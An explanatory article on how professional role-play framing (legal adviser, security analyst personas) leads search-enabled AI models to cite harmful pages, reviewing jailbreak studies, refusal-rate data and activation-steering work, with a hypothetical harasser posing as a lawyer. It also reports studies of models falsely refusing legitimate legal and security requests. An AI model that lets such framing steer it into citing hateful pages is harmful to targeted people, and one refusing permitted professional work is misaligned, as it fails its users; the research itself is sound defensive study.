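# Professional role-play framing that leads search-enabled AI models to cite harmful websites

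## What is professional role-play framing, and where can it act on a model that searches the web?

Professional role-play framing means wording a request to an AI system so that it reads as part of somebody's job. The user might tell the system to act as a legal adviser, or explain that the material is for a security report. Many people do this innocently because they want an answer written for a professional, but the same wording can disguise a request for material that the system would otherwise refuse to supply. A system that searches the web can supply such material by linking to a harmful page and presenting it as evidence in a calm, well-organised answer, even if the system's own text contains nothing harmful.

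These systems run on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce text of their own. Without further training, a language model would continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore add safety training, most prominently reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Among other things, this teaches the model to refuse, which means saying openly that it will not help. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also describes filters outside the model that check inputs or outputs against a list of forbidden categories and block whatever matches.

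A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user gives the model) written to get around these safeguards. It requires no access to the model's internals. Typically, the model refuses a plain request but answers the same request when it is disguised. An answer isn't necessarily harmful, though, since it may still be bland and useless to an attacker.

### Persona, role and purpose

A professional framing can contain three things, which discussions of role-play often conflate. An assigned persona is an identity the user gives the model ("act as a legal adviser"). A claimed role is an identity the user claims ("I am a lawyer"). A stated professional purpose describes what the task is for and doesn't require an identity ("I need these pages as exhibits in a harassment case").

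One prompt can combine an assigned persona, a claimed role and a stated purpose. An assigned persona is openly fictional, as when a user tells the model to act as a lawyer. A claimed role is a statement of fact about the user, which may be false and which the model usually cannot check. A stated purpose is a promise about how the material will be used, and even a genuine lawyer could break it. Because of these differences, an experiment that varies only the model's persona is weak evidence about what happens when users claim a profession for themselves.

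Persona jailbreaks are almost as old as ChatGPT, and from 2022 to 2024 their history mainly concerns the text that chatbots wrote. The best-known examples were the "Do Anything Now" prompts, in which users told ChatGPT to play a chatbot without rules. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Not all of them relied on a persona, but five reached a success rate of 95% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. After OpenAI's November 2023 release, about 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time, but changing 10% of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues automated the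 method by having GPT-4 invent characters likely to comply with a given harmful request and write the prompts that would make a model play them. Across 43 categories of harm, the share of answers that a classifier rated harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, and the same prompts raised it from 1.40% to 61.03% for Anthropic's Claude 2. Their running example, an "Aggressive Propagandist", complies because of its character, whereas a professional persona such as a lawyer comes with a respectable reason to comply. The figures also describe models that their makers have since replaced several times.

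### The search pipeline

A search-enabled model is a language model that queries the live web and answers with citations to the pages it found. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *CREST-Search*, write its work as two operations. In the first, the user's query q goes to a retrieval step R, which returns a set D of k web pages or snippets:

R(q) → D = {d₁, d₂, …, dₖ}

In the second, the model M takes the query and the pages together and produces the answer r, which contains references to pages in D:

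M(q, D) → r

The query, q, appears in both lines. It influences which pages the search returns and what the model then does with them. A professional framing is part of q, so it can affect both steps.

The set D is often larger than the user notices. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial products. Grok returned 25 web addresses for each query, and ChatGPT Search returned about 15. Most products split their output into the answer, the references beside each paragraph, and a longer list of sources that usually stayed hidden until the user clicked on it. Microsoft's Copilot showed no such list, only the pages its answer referred to.

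Real products also complicate the first formula. Microsoft's documentation describes a mode without reasoning in which the model forwards the user's query directly to the search tool and relies on the top-ranked results, which is more or less R(q). Google says its Gemini models first determine whether a search would improve the answer, then write one or more search queries of their own. The search engine therefore receives a new query, q′, which may keep only part of the user's wording. OpenAI says its reasoning models can also open a page and search for text inside it, so they may read more than a snippet before answering. In Google's format, each citation links a specific part of the answer to a web address, so the linked page appears as support for that part.

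Neither formula has a term for refusal. The model could decline before it searches, while it composes q′, after it has read D, or when it writes r, and a separate filter could act at any of these points. Outsiders mostly cannot tell which of these happens in a given product, so Chen and colleagues treat commercial systems as black boxes, submitting queries and inspecting the outputs.

### Response, citation and combined risk

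An answer with links can do harm through its own text or through the pages it cites. Response risk means that the model's own text contains harmful content, such as harassment. Citation risk means that a cited page contains harmful words or images, even if the model's own text is harmless. When both occur, Chen and colleagues call it combined risk. Safety testing for ordinary chatbots concentrates on response risk, because a chatbot without search has no pages to cite.

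Chen and colleagues credit this scheme to Luo and colleagues, whose scale instead grades how directly an answer exposes a user to a malicious site. The risk is high if the answer cites the site outright, medium if it cites the site with a warning or identifies the legitimate site, and low if the site appears only in the list of sources. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, renames these grades main, warning and source risk. Luo and colleagues drew their test material from databases of phishing and other malicious sites, which are dangerous because of what they do to a visitor. CREST-Search deals with harmful page content, namely harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

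The two schemes therefore classify some answers differently. If a model links to a hateful page and warns the reader about it, the warning lowers the grade on Luo's scale but makes no difference under Chen's definition, because the cited page is still hateful. If the model retrieves a harmful page but leaves it out of its answer, Luo still rates this as a low risk, while Chen doesn't count it as a citation risk.

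### Role play as a search attack

CREST-Search (October 2025) is a framework for red-teaming, which means attacking a system so that its developers can find its faults. It generates search queries that look benign but lead the model to cite harmful pages. One of its strategies, keyword injection, adds terms typical of harmful sites to an otherwise innocent query. Another, exaggeration, overstates the request until fringe pages become the most likely match.

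The remaining strategy is role play, which Chen and colleagues define as steering the model into a particular "identity, context, or scenario" that hides the query's malicious intent. Their examples are telling the model to act as a legal adviser or to simulate a cybersecurity analyst. They write that such an instruction may bypass the model's safety filters and cause it to fetch and cite harmful sites "as seemingly authoritative evidence".

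A professional framing might stop a model from refusing without affecting which pages it then cites. Or the model might never have refused the plain query, and the framing might matter only because it changes the search terms or the choice of sources. Chen and colleagues report high success rates for all their strategies, but those rates alone don't show that the framing caused the successes.

The definition is also broad. Both examples are assigned personas, but "context, or scenario" allows for a stated purpose and probably a claimed role. Under this definition, a query counts as role play only if it conceals malicious intent, which no one can determine from its wording.

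### The lawyer and the exhibits

In a hypothetical case, someone wants to find web pages that harass a particular minority, perhaps to join in. The model is likely to refuse a direct request, so they present it as legal work. They ask the model to act as a legal adviser whose client is bringing a harassment claim, and to collect pages that could serve as exhibits.

The refusal check, whether it comes from the model's own training or from an input filter, applies to the whole prompt. The prompt contains a profession, a purpose that most people would approve of, and a request for links. It doesn't ask the model to write anything abusive, and it mentions harassment only as the wrong that the lawyer is fighting. A check that weighs apparent intent is therefore likely to let the prompt through. A cruder filter that looks for slurs would also pass it, because it contains none.

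Products differ in what they send to the search engine. If the model forwards the prompt unchanged, the engine receives the legal vocabulary too, and some of the results may be statutes and law firms' websites. If the model writes its own query, q′, it will probably reduce the task to the group's name and a few words such as "harassment" and "posts", leaving out the lawyer. q′ may then closely resemble the direct request that the user avoided making, and the engine matches and ranks pages without any information about why the user wants them.

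Suppose k is ten and D contains several news reports, a court judgment, an advocacy group's guide for victims, and one forum thread where the harassment is taking place. The model then reads D together with q, in which the user asks for exhibits. A news report or a judgment would be a better source for most questions about harassment, but here the thread is the exhibit the user asked for. The framing has made the most harmful page in D also the most relevant, so a model that tries to be helpful has a good reason to cite it.

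The resulting answer might note in a sober tone that a forum thread contains repeated abuse of the group over several months, that this could help establish a pattern of conduct, and that the client should preserve a dated copy. It then links to the thread. Because r reads like ordinary legal advice, a filter that checks only r would probably pass it, but the link takes the user to the abuse they wanted to find. The answer therefore carries citation risk without response risk. *CREST-Search* has since appeared at ICML 2026 under the title *When Search Goes Wrong*, and its plain-language summary also describes how a model can retrieve harmful material even when its own response appears safe.

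Small changes move the case from one category to another. If the model quotes the worst posts in its answer, the risk becomes combined. If it cites only the judgment and the news reports, there is no citation risk, even though the thread is still in D. The cybersecurity analyst in the other example from Chen and colleagues is a similar case, since a live phishing page plays roughly the same role for an analyst as the thread does for a lawyer.

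A real lawyer could send exactly the same words, and the link to the thread would be the right answer, because the abuse itself is a better exhibit than a summary of it. The model would receive the same q and could return the same r. Chen and colleagues score citation risk with an automated detector that reads the cited page, and such a detector would flag the page for both the lawyer and the harasser. The two cases differ in who opens the page and what they do with it, and any rule for handling a profession that the model cannot verify has to work without that information.

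## How much does a persona reduce refusals?

A user who asks a model to act as a legal adviser gets a link to the forum thread only if the model agrees to help. Most experiments on personas study this step. Researchers give a model harmful requests with and without a persona and record the refusal rate, which is the share of requests that the model openly declines. Some also record the harmful-answer rate, which is the share of requests that get an answer rated as harmful by a judge, usually another language model. In the most detailed of these experiments, the harmful-answer rate hardly changed even though the refusal rate fell.

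### Fewer refusals, about as many harmful answers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 520 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 1,200 prompts from TrustLLM. The TrustLLM prompts were already jailbreaks, so they disguised the request before any persona was added.

Zhang and colleagues started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films and removed the names and backstories. An automated process then varied the descriptions over many rounds and kept the ones that led to the fewest refusals. This process used 200 TrustLLM prompts that were separate from the requests behind the published results. For each model, the researchers put the selected persona in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and scored only the model's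 first answer.

| Model and requests | Refusal rate, no persona | Refusal rate, persona | Harmful-answer rate, no persona | Harmful-answer rate, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |

On AdvBench, the persona removed nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's refusals, but harmful answers only went from about 25 to 26 out of 520. On TrustLLM, the harmful-answer rate rose by six to eight percentage points, perhaps because those prompts already disguised their requests, which helped elicit harmful answers.

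The two measures give different results because a model can avoid refusing without doing what the user asked. For example, a model asked how to break into an email account might reply in character with general remarks about passwords. A refusal classifier wouldn't flag this reply, but the user still doesn't know how to break in. With the persona in place, at least 93.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on AdvBench were neither refusals nor rated as harmful by the judge.

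Zhang and colleagues also found answers that opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful information anyway. Even without a persona, GPT-4o-mini refused 98.7% of AdvBench prompts and gave harmful answers to 4.8%, so at least 3.5% of its answers received both labels. The overlap is much larger for GPTFuzzer, an older attack that automatically recombines known jailbreak prompts. On TrustLLM, GPT-4o-mini refused 92.8% of the GPTFuzzer prompts and gave harmful answers to 47.9%, so at least 40.7% of its answers received both labels.

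Some of those answers may really have been refusals followed by help, but I would be surprised if that explained all of them.

So much overlap suggests that at least one of the two automated judges was often wrong. GPT-4o-mini was the harm judge, so it graded its own answers in half of the main tests. The changes of less than one percentage point on AdvBench are too small to support a conclusion either way.

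### Adding the persona to another attack

The persona had a clearer effect on harm when Zhang and colleagues combined it with PAP, an attack that rewrites a harmful request persuasively so that its intent looks innocuous. On AdvBench, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers 48.1% of the time with PAP alone and 68.1% with the persona added. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 54.6% to 71.2%. The gains on TrustLLM were about half as large, at nine to ten percentage points.

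With PAP alone, the models refused in well over half of the AdvBench cases. Adding the persona cut refusals to 0.8% for both models. Harmful answers rose by roughly one for every three fewer refusals. This fits the idea that the persona gets the model to respond, while the persuasive rewording influences what it writes.

The same judge also rated the severity of each answer from 1 (no harm) to 5 (maximum harm). Adding the persona to PAP raised the AdvBench average only from 3.10 to 3.13 for GPT-4o-mini and lowered it from 3.30 to 3.14 for GPT-4o. If a fifth of all answers had changed from refusals to serious harm, the average should have risen noticeably, so either the additional harmful answers were mild or the persona made other answers milder.

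Combining the persona with other attacks gave mixed results. When requests were written in transliterated Arabic, the persona raised GPT-4o's harmful-answer rate on AdvBench from 26.9% to 51.0%, even though the model still refused 68.3% of the time. With GPTFuzzer on TrustLLM, the persona lowered GPT-4o's rate from 43.1% to 40.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the selection, this time keeping the personas that produced the most harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini. On TrustLLM, the new winner used alone drew harmful answers 45.1% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the persona selected to prevent refusals, even though the model refused more often (23.7% against 3.4%). But it did not improve PAP, which scored 43.7% with this persona and 44.1% without any. A persona that prevents more refusals can therefore produce fewer harmful answers, so refusal rates alone are not a reliable measure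 of the harm a persona produces.

A prompt like the lawyer's is closer to the combined attack than to a bare persona, because it includes both an identity and a respectable reason for the request. If the PAP results apply here, the reason may reduce refusals at least as much as the identity does.

### Ordinary personas and other models

The results for the 35 original characters, which had not been through forty rounds of selection, are closer to what happens when someone simply types "act as a legal adviser". These characters reduced refusals much less. With the most effective of them in the system prompt, GPT-4o-mini still refused 47.5% of AdvBench requests and GPT-4o refused 93.7%. On TrustLLM, none of the 35 lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate, which was 90.9% with no persona and at least 92.0% with any of them. These figures are for the best of the 35 in each case, so a typical character did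 less.

The position of the persona also mattered, at least for the smaller model. Moving the personas from the system prompt to the beginning of the user's message raised GPT-4o-mini's lowest refusal rate on AdvBench from 47.5% to 62.7%, and moving them to the end raised it to 84.8%. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 93.7% and 95.6% in all three positions. People using a finished search product usually control only their own messages, whereas developers building on the same model can write the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues' main results therefore apply to an attacker with more control than most users of such products have.

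The selected personas also reduced refusals in models that had played no part in the selection. The persona from GPT-4o-mini worked almost as well on GPT-4o, whose AdvBench refusals fell from 99.2% to 1.5%. With the same persona, refusals fell from 99.6% to 24.6% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, but only to 87.5% on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had started at the same rate. The persona from GPT-4o reduced refusals by DeepSeek-V3 from 98.7% to 62.7%. In all four cases, the harmful-answer rate on AdvBench stayed below 10%.

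A persona that barely affects Llama's answers to plain requests can still matter when combined with another jailbreak method. When Zhang and colleagues added the same persona to PAP, Llama's harmful-answer rate on AdvBench rose from 49.3% to 80.5%, the largest increase in any of the four transfers.

All of these personas derive from fictional characters and were selected for reducing refusals. The results show that a persona can nearly eliminate refusals in some models, but not whether a lawyer or doctor persona would do the same.

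### Personas and hate speech

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different research group, tested personas while producing synthetic hate speech for training detectors. It compared direct requests with persona-based ones, using 100 personas and 34 identity groups for 3,400 prompts in each condition. With personas, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

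The differences between models are large, but the persona prompts also presented the task as fiction writing, a framing that Zhang, Yang and colleagues credit with reducing refusals. A model that agreed might have responded to the character, the fiction framing or both.

Some of the fall in refusals may also reflect less objectionable requests, if the published comparison draws on the project's full run of 155,380 prompts per model. Half the prompts in that run asked for positive views of a group. For all three models, the run's share of prompts with no usable answer matches the refusal rate with a persona to the decimal place.

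As in the AdvBench tests, a model that agreed to answer did not always produce the harmful material. In the full dataset, at least four of six automated judges labelled 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's usable answers as hate speech. Elsewhere the paper gives the same model's hate rate as 21.3% for personas inferred from posts on 4chan, an online forum known for extreme content, and 6.8% for personas from a general collection. Those two rates cannot average to 3.6%, so the exact level is uncertain, but all three are far below the share of prompts the model answered.

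The general collection covers a range of occupations, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't give a separate refusal rate for each, so their results don't isolate the effect of a profession either.

### Who appears to be asking

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024. For newer models, the best controlled evidence concerns the identity of the person making the request. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. All three models had reasoning switched on, so they worked through each request before answering. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were similar in length, tone and context, but only one prompt in each pair used a principle of persuasion. They tested seven principles and ran 500 conversations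 for each combination of principle, substance, model and prompt version, for a total of 126,000.

Across all seven principles, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. For authority, the principle closest to a professional claim, compliance rose from 25% to 35%. In the published example of the authority test, the model plays a chemistry student in both versions, and only the character asking the question changes, from a stranger to a famous scientist. The difference therefore comes from the asker's standing. This is a cleaner comparison than persona versus no persona, but the asker is a character in a story rather than a user who writes "I am a chemist."

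A family tie had a larger effect than eminence. Compliance rose from 23% to 45% when prompts appealed to a shared identity, a principle Meincke and colleagues call unity. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports one case in which changing the asker from an unknown woman to "your sister" raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. Being someone's sister implies no credentials or professional need for the information, so models may respond to social cues unrelated to expertise. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, though, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the prompts' wording.

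Their compliance rates are also a poor measure of how often these models refuse in general, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so that persuasion could make a difference. A judge model sorted the answers into no, partial and full compliance, since newer models often name some ingredients but withhold quantities or temperatures.

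*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, had found a much larger rise for GPT-4o-mini, from 33.3% to 72.0%. Newer models may resist persuasion better, but the earlier study also used an easier request, to insult the user, so the difference between the two results isn't a direct measure of improvement.

Authority can also sway models on harmless questions. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that changed only the stated source of a wrong answer to a trivia question. The models accepted the wrong answer more often as the source became more authoritative. This is evidence that models defer to authority, but a model that accepts an expert's factual claim might still refuse to give the same expert a dangerous recipe.

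### When a professional claim backfires

Two studies of real professional fields found the opposite effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four small open-weight models, which a court or law firm can run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. It used 1,000 requests that sound harmful but are legitimate, split evenly across five categories such as violence and illegal activity. The models received each request in four versions: alone, after a claim to be a defence lawyer, after a claim to be legal counsel for a national supreme court, and after a known type of role-play jailbreak.

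In Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, both legal claims raised refusals significantly, and the supreme court claim usually raised them more than the defence lawyer claim. Kucherenko and colleagues report twofold to twentyfold increases. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), an earlier version of the same paper, Apertus refused 4 of 200 requests on sexual topics without a claim and 34 when the user claimed to be a lawyer. Gemma and Apertus refused more often when the user politely stated a legal job than when the user tried the jailbreak.

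Qwen 3 was the only model whose refusals did not change significantly with the legal claims. It refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without them. The effect also varied by language. Across the five categories combined, the supreme court claim multiplied Apertus's refusals by about sixteen in French but by less than two in German.

Kucherenko and colleagues then tested the supreme court claim on 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments, asking the models to extract key information. With the claim, Llama's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the claim, so the effect Gemma had shown on the artificial requests disappeared on real ones.

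*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in security work. It analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The tested models, which date from 2024, refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's defensive role or authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Among prompts containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned the role or authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not.

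Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, which would produce a gap even if the statement had no effect. Campbell and colleagues addressed this by rewording refused prompts to remove the statement, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their interpretation but probably overstates the effect. If they reran only the prompts that had failed, some might have succeeded on a second attempt without any rewording. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% also implies that only about 6% of the prompts contained such a statement, so the sample was small.

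Both studies measured false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests. They show that stating a profession can make a model more likely to refuse an honest lawyer or analyst. They don't show that it would also make a model refuse harmful requests more often. Most models already refuse plainly harmful requests nearly every time, and stating a profession might still make them more likely to comply.

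None of these experiments takes a clearly harmful request and changes only whether a lawyer, doctor or security researcher appears in the prompt. Such a test would also need a neutral persona, because a model might respond to having any role at all. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that either of two personas sharply reduced refusals, compared with no persona, in a psychology experiment about dividing rewards between groups. That result does not show whether the personas' particular traits mattered or whether any assigned identity, even just a name, would have had the same effect. For the user with the harassment case, the legal role might remove a refusal, provoke one, or make no difference, depending on the model and on whether the model is asked to act as a lawyer or the user claims to be one.

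## Why would a persona change what a model refuses?

Refusal rates measure only a model's behaviour, so different changes inside the model could produce the same fall in refusals. Research on jailbreaks offers three explanations.

One possible explanation is misrecognition, where the persona makes a harmful request look harmless, so the model doesn't refuse it. If so, the model's internal state after reading the disguised request should resemble its state after reading a harmless one.

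Another possible explanation is suppressed refusal, in which the model still detects that the request is harmful but the persona keeps it from refusing. If so, internal signs that the model has detected harm should stay strong while signs of refusal weaken, and cancelling the persona's effect should bring the refusal back.

The remaining explanation is competing objectives. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a persona prompt may shift a model towards following instructions. If so, the wording of the instructions should matter a great deal, even when the topic stays the same. This explanation is compatible with either of the others, because it addresses why a model is vulnerable, while they address what happens as it processes a particular prompt.

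### Competing objectives

The idea comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. One experiment asked the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless, but a refusal is unlikely to follow such a phrase, and GPT-4 gave help that it otherwise refused. Changing the phrase to "Hello!" removed the effect. Banning the usual wording of a refusal also worked, but reversing the rules produced no forbidden answers.

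Wei and colleagues explain the "Do Anything Now" prompts in the same way. These prompts include many instructions on how to play the character and tell the model to start its output with the character's name. If this explanation is right, the character's personality may matter less than the instructions that come with it.

The lawyer's prompt from the harassment example assigns a role but sets no such rules, so the competing-objectives explanation fits it less well. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does classify a harmful request disguised as an educational enquiry as a case of competing objectives, on the grounds that the model prioritizes helpfulness over harmlessness. But that assumes the model detected the harm and helped anyway. If the disguise hid the harm, the two objectives never conflicted. The model's answer would look the same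 in both cases, so researchers have to examine its internal state to tell them apart.

### Refusal as a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular way for the numbers to change together.

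Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one request and leaves the difference between the two sets. The researchers did this at every layer and at each fixed token that chat software inserts after the user's message. They then kept the single direction that best controlled refusal.

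To strengthen the direction, they added it to an activation x:

x′ = x + r

To remove it, they projected it out, which means subtracting whatever part of x lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

r̂ is r scaled to length one, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends in that direction. In two dimensions, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), projecting out r̂ leaves (0, 4).

In 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), removing the direction made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

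Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction itself might represent something like harm or danger. A persona that weakens the direction would make the model fail to recognize harm if the direction represents harm, but would suppress refusal if it represents the act of declining.

Refusal may not be a single thing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for other kinds, such as refusals due to a missing capability. But steering a model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

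### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that three small chat models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in their activations. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token the chat software adds after the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Deleting the added tokens cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that much of the refusal forms only after the model has read the request.

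Researchers tested whether the harm and refusal directions in a model's activations do different things by asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. A model can therefore be steered into refusing without changing its judgement of harm.

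Zhao and colleagues then examined successful jailbreaks, checking whether each prompt's activations were closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They compared persuasive rewrites, such as the PAP attack, with ready-made templates into which the attacker inserts a request, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompts. On Llama 2, 41.6% of the successful persuasive prompts had activations closer to those of harmful requests, compared with 100% of the templates. On Llama 3, the figures were 65.0% and 100%. Persuasion had often led these models to represent harmful requests as harmless, while the templates had prevented a refusal even though the models still represented the requests as harmful.

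Alibaba's Qwen2 showed the reverse, with 75.0% of persuasive prompts registering as harmful but only 53.5% of templates. The explanation therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt.

If personas tend to suppress refusal and persuasive rewriting tends to disguise harm, the two would act on different steps. That could explain why adding a persona to PAP raised the harmful-answer rate much more than a persona alone did, though nobody measured activations in that experiment.

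### Steering a model towards compliance

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested suppressed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first computed a "compliant persona" direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations under two sets of eight instructions. One set told the model to answer fully and without hedging, and the other told it to withhold information, evade or refuse. They also computed a refusal direction using the method of Arditi and colleagues.

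They then gave each model 313 harmful requests while adding the persona direction at layer 20, which is well past the middle of both Llama (32 layers) and Qwen (28 layers). Finally, they tried to restore refusal by projecting out the persona direction or by adding the refusal direction.

| Intervention | Llama refusal rate | Qwen refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
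| Persona added, then projected out at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then projected out at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then projected out at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

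Adding the persona direction nearly eliminated Llama's refusals, and projecting it out at the same layer restored almost all of them. That recovery is expected, because the projection immediately follows the addition and largely undoes it. The results at layer 22 are more informative. Removing the persona direction there brought the refusal rate back up to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%, so the effect is specific to the persona direction.

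The persona direction also isn't just the reverse of the refusal direction. Zhong and Li compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. The cosine was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the directions are nearly at right angles and the persona doesn't work mainly by cancelling refusal. Some cancellation may still contribute, because the steering was strong and the cosine is several times larger in magnitude than what they measured for a random direction.

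Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 had no useful effect, but adding it at layer 22 restored some of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but the persona stops the later layers from expressing it.

The experiment shows that interfering with a late stage of processing is enough to stop refusals. However, the persona entered at layer 20, so it could not affect how earlier layers processed the request. A written persona is present from the first layer and could change that earlier processing too. The experiment could not have detected whether a written persona also makes the model misrecognize the request.

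Half of the persona's instructions told the model to withhold or refuse, so the direction may capture willingness to answer more than identity. One of the eight compliant instructions told the model to answer as a professional would answer a colleague, but none named a profession. The effect might differ with a lawyer persona, a written prompt, or a model with more than 7 or 8 billion parameters.

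As in the behavioural studies, harmful answers rose by less than refusals fell. An automated judge flagged 42.2% of the steered Llama's outputs as harmful. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor flagged as harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off topic. The same steering left answers to 50 harmless questions coherent, so it hadn't simply broken the model.

The bypass figure also deserves some caution. When the researchers added the refusal direction at layer 14, one judge flagged 98.1% of Llama's answers as unsafe, but another found almost no harmful information in them.

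### Where lawyers sit among a model's personas

Refusing is part of how a chatbot's default character behaves, so a persona might work by replacing that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how models represent this default character, which they call the Assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each role across up to 1,200 answers. They subtracted the average of all the fully played roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The result, the Assistant axis, measures how far the model is from its usual character.

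They also tested the persona jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues, which drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the models towards the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so a persona can affect what a model says as well as whether it answers.

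In a further test, the model played one of the roles while answering an unrelated question, and then received a harmful question. The further it had moved from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

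Professional roles barely move the model away from the Assistant. Analysts, reviewers and consultants sit near the Assistant end of the axis, and Lu and colleagues include "lawyer" among 50 roles close to it. A model asked to be a lawyer typically offered legal help while still describing itself as a language model. Activations at that end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers. If villainous characters produce harm by moving the model away from the Assistant, a legal adviser role must produce it through a different mechanism.

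The axis does not explain Zhong and Li's result either. Their compliant direction was nearly perpendicular to the axis, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13, so a model can become more compliant without moving far from its default character. Personas can also make models more cautious. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a detailed "Safety Monitor" persona increased refusals of attacks by 17.7% on one benchmark.

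### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Different prompts may succeed for different reasons, but a single direction explains every jailbreak the same way. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead look for the fewest internal changes that would make a particular jailbreak fail.

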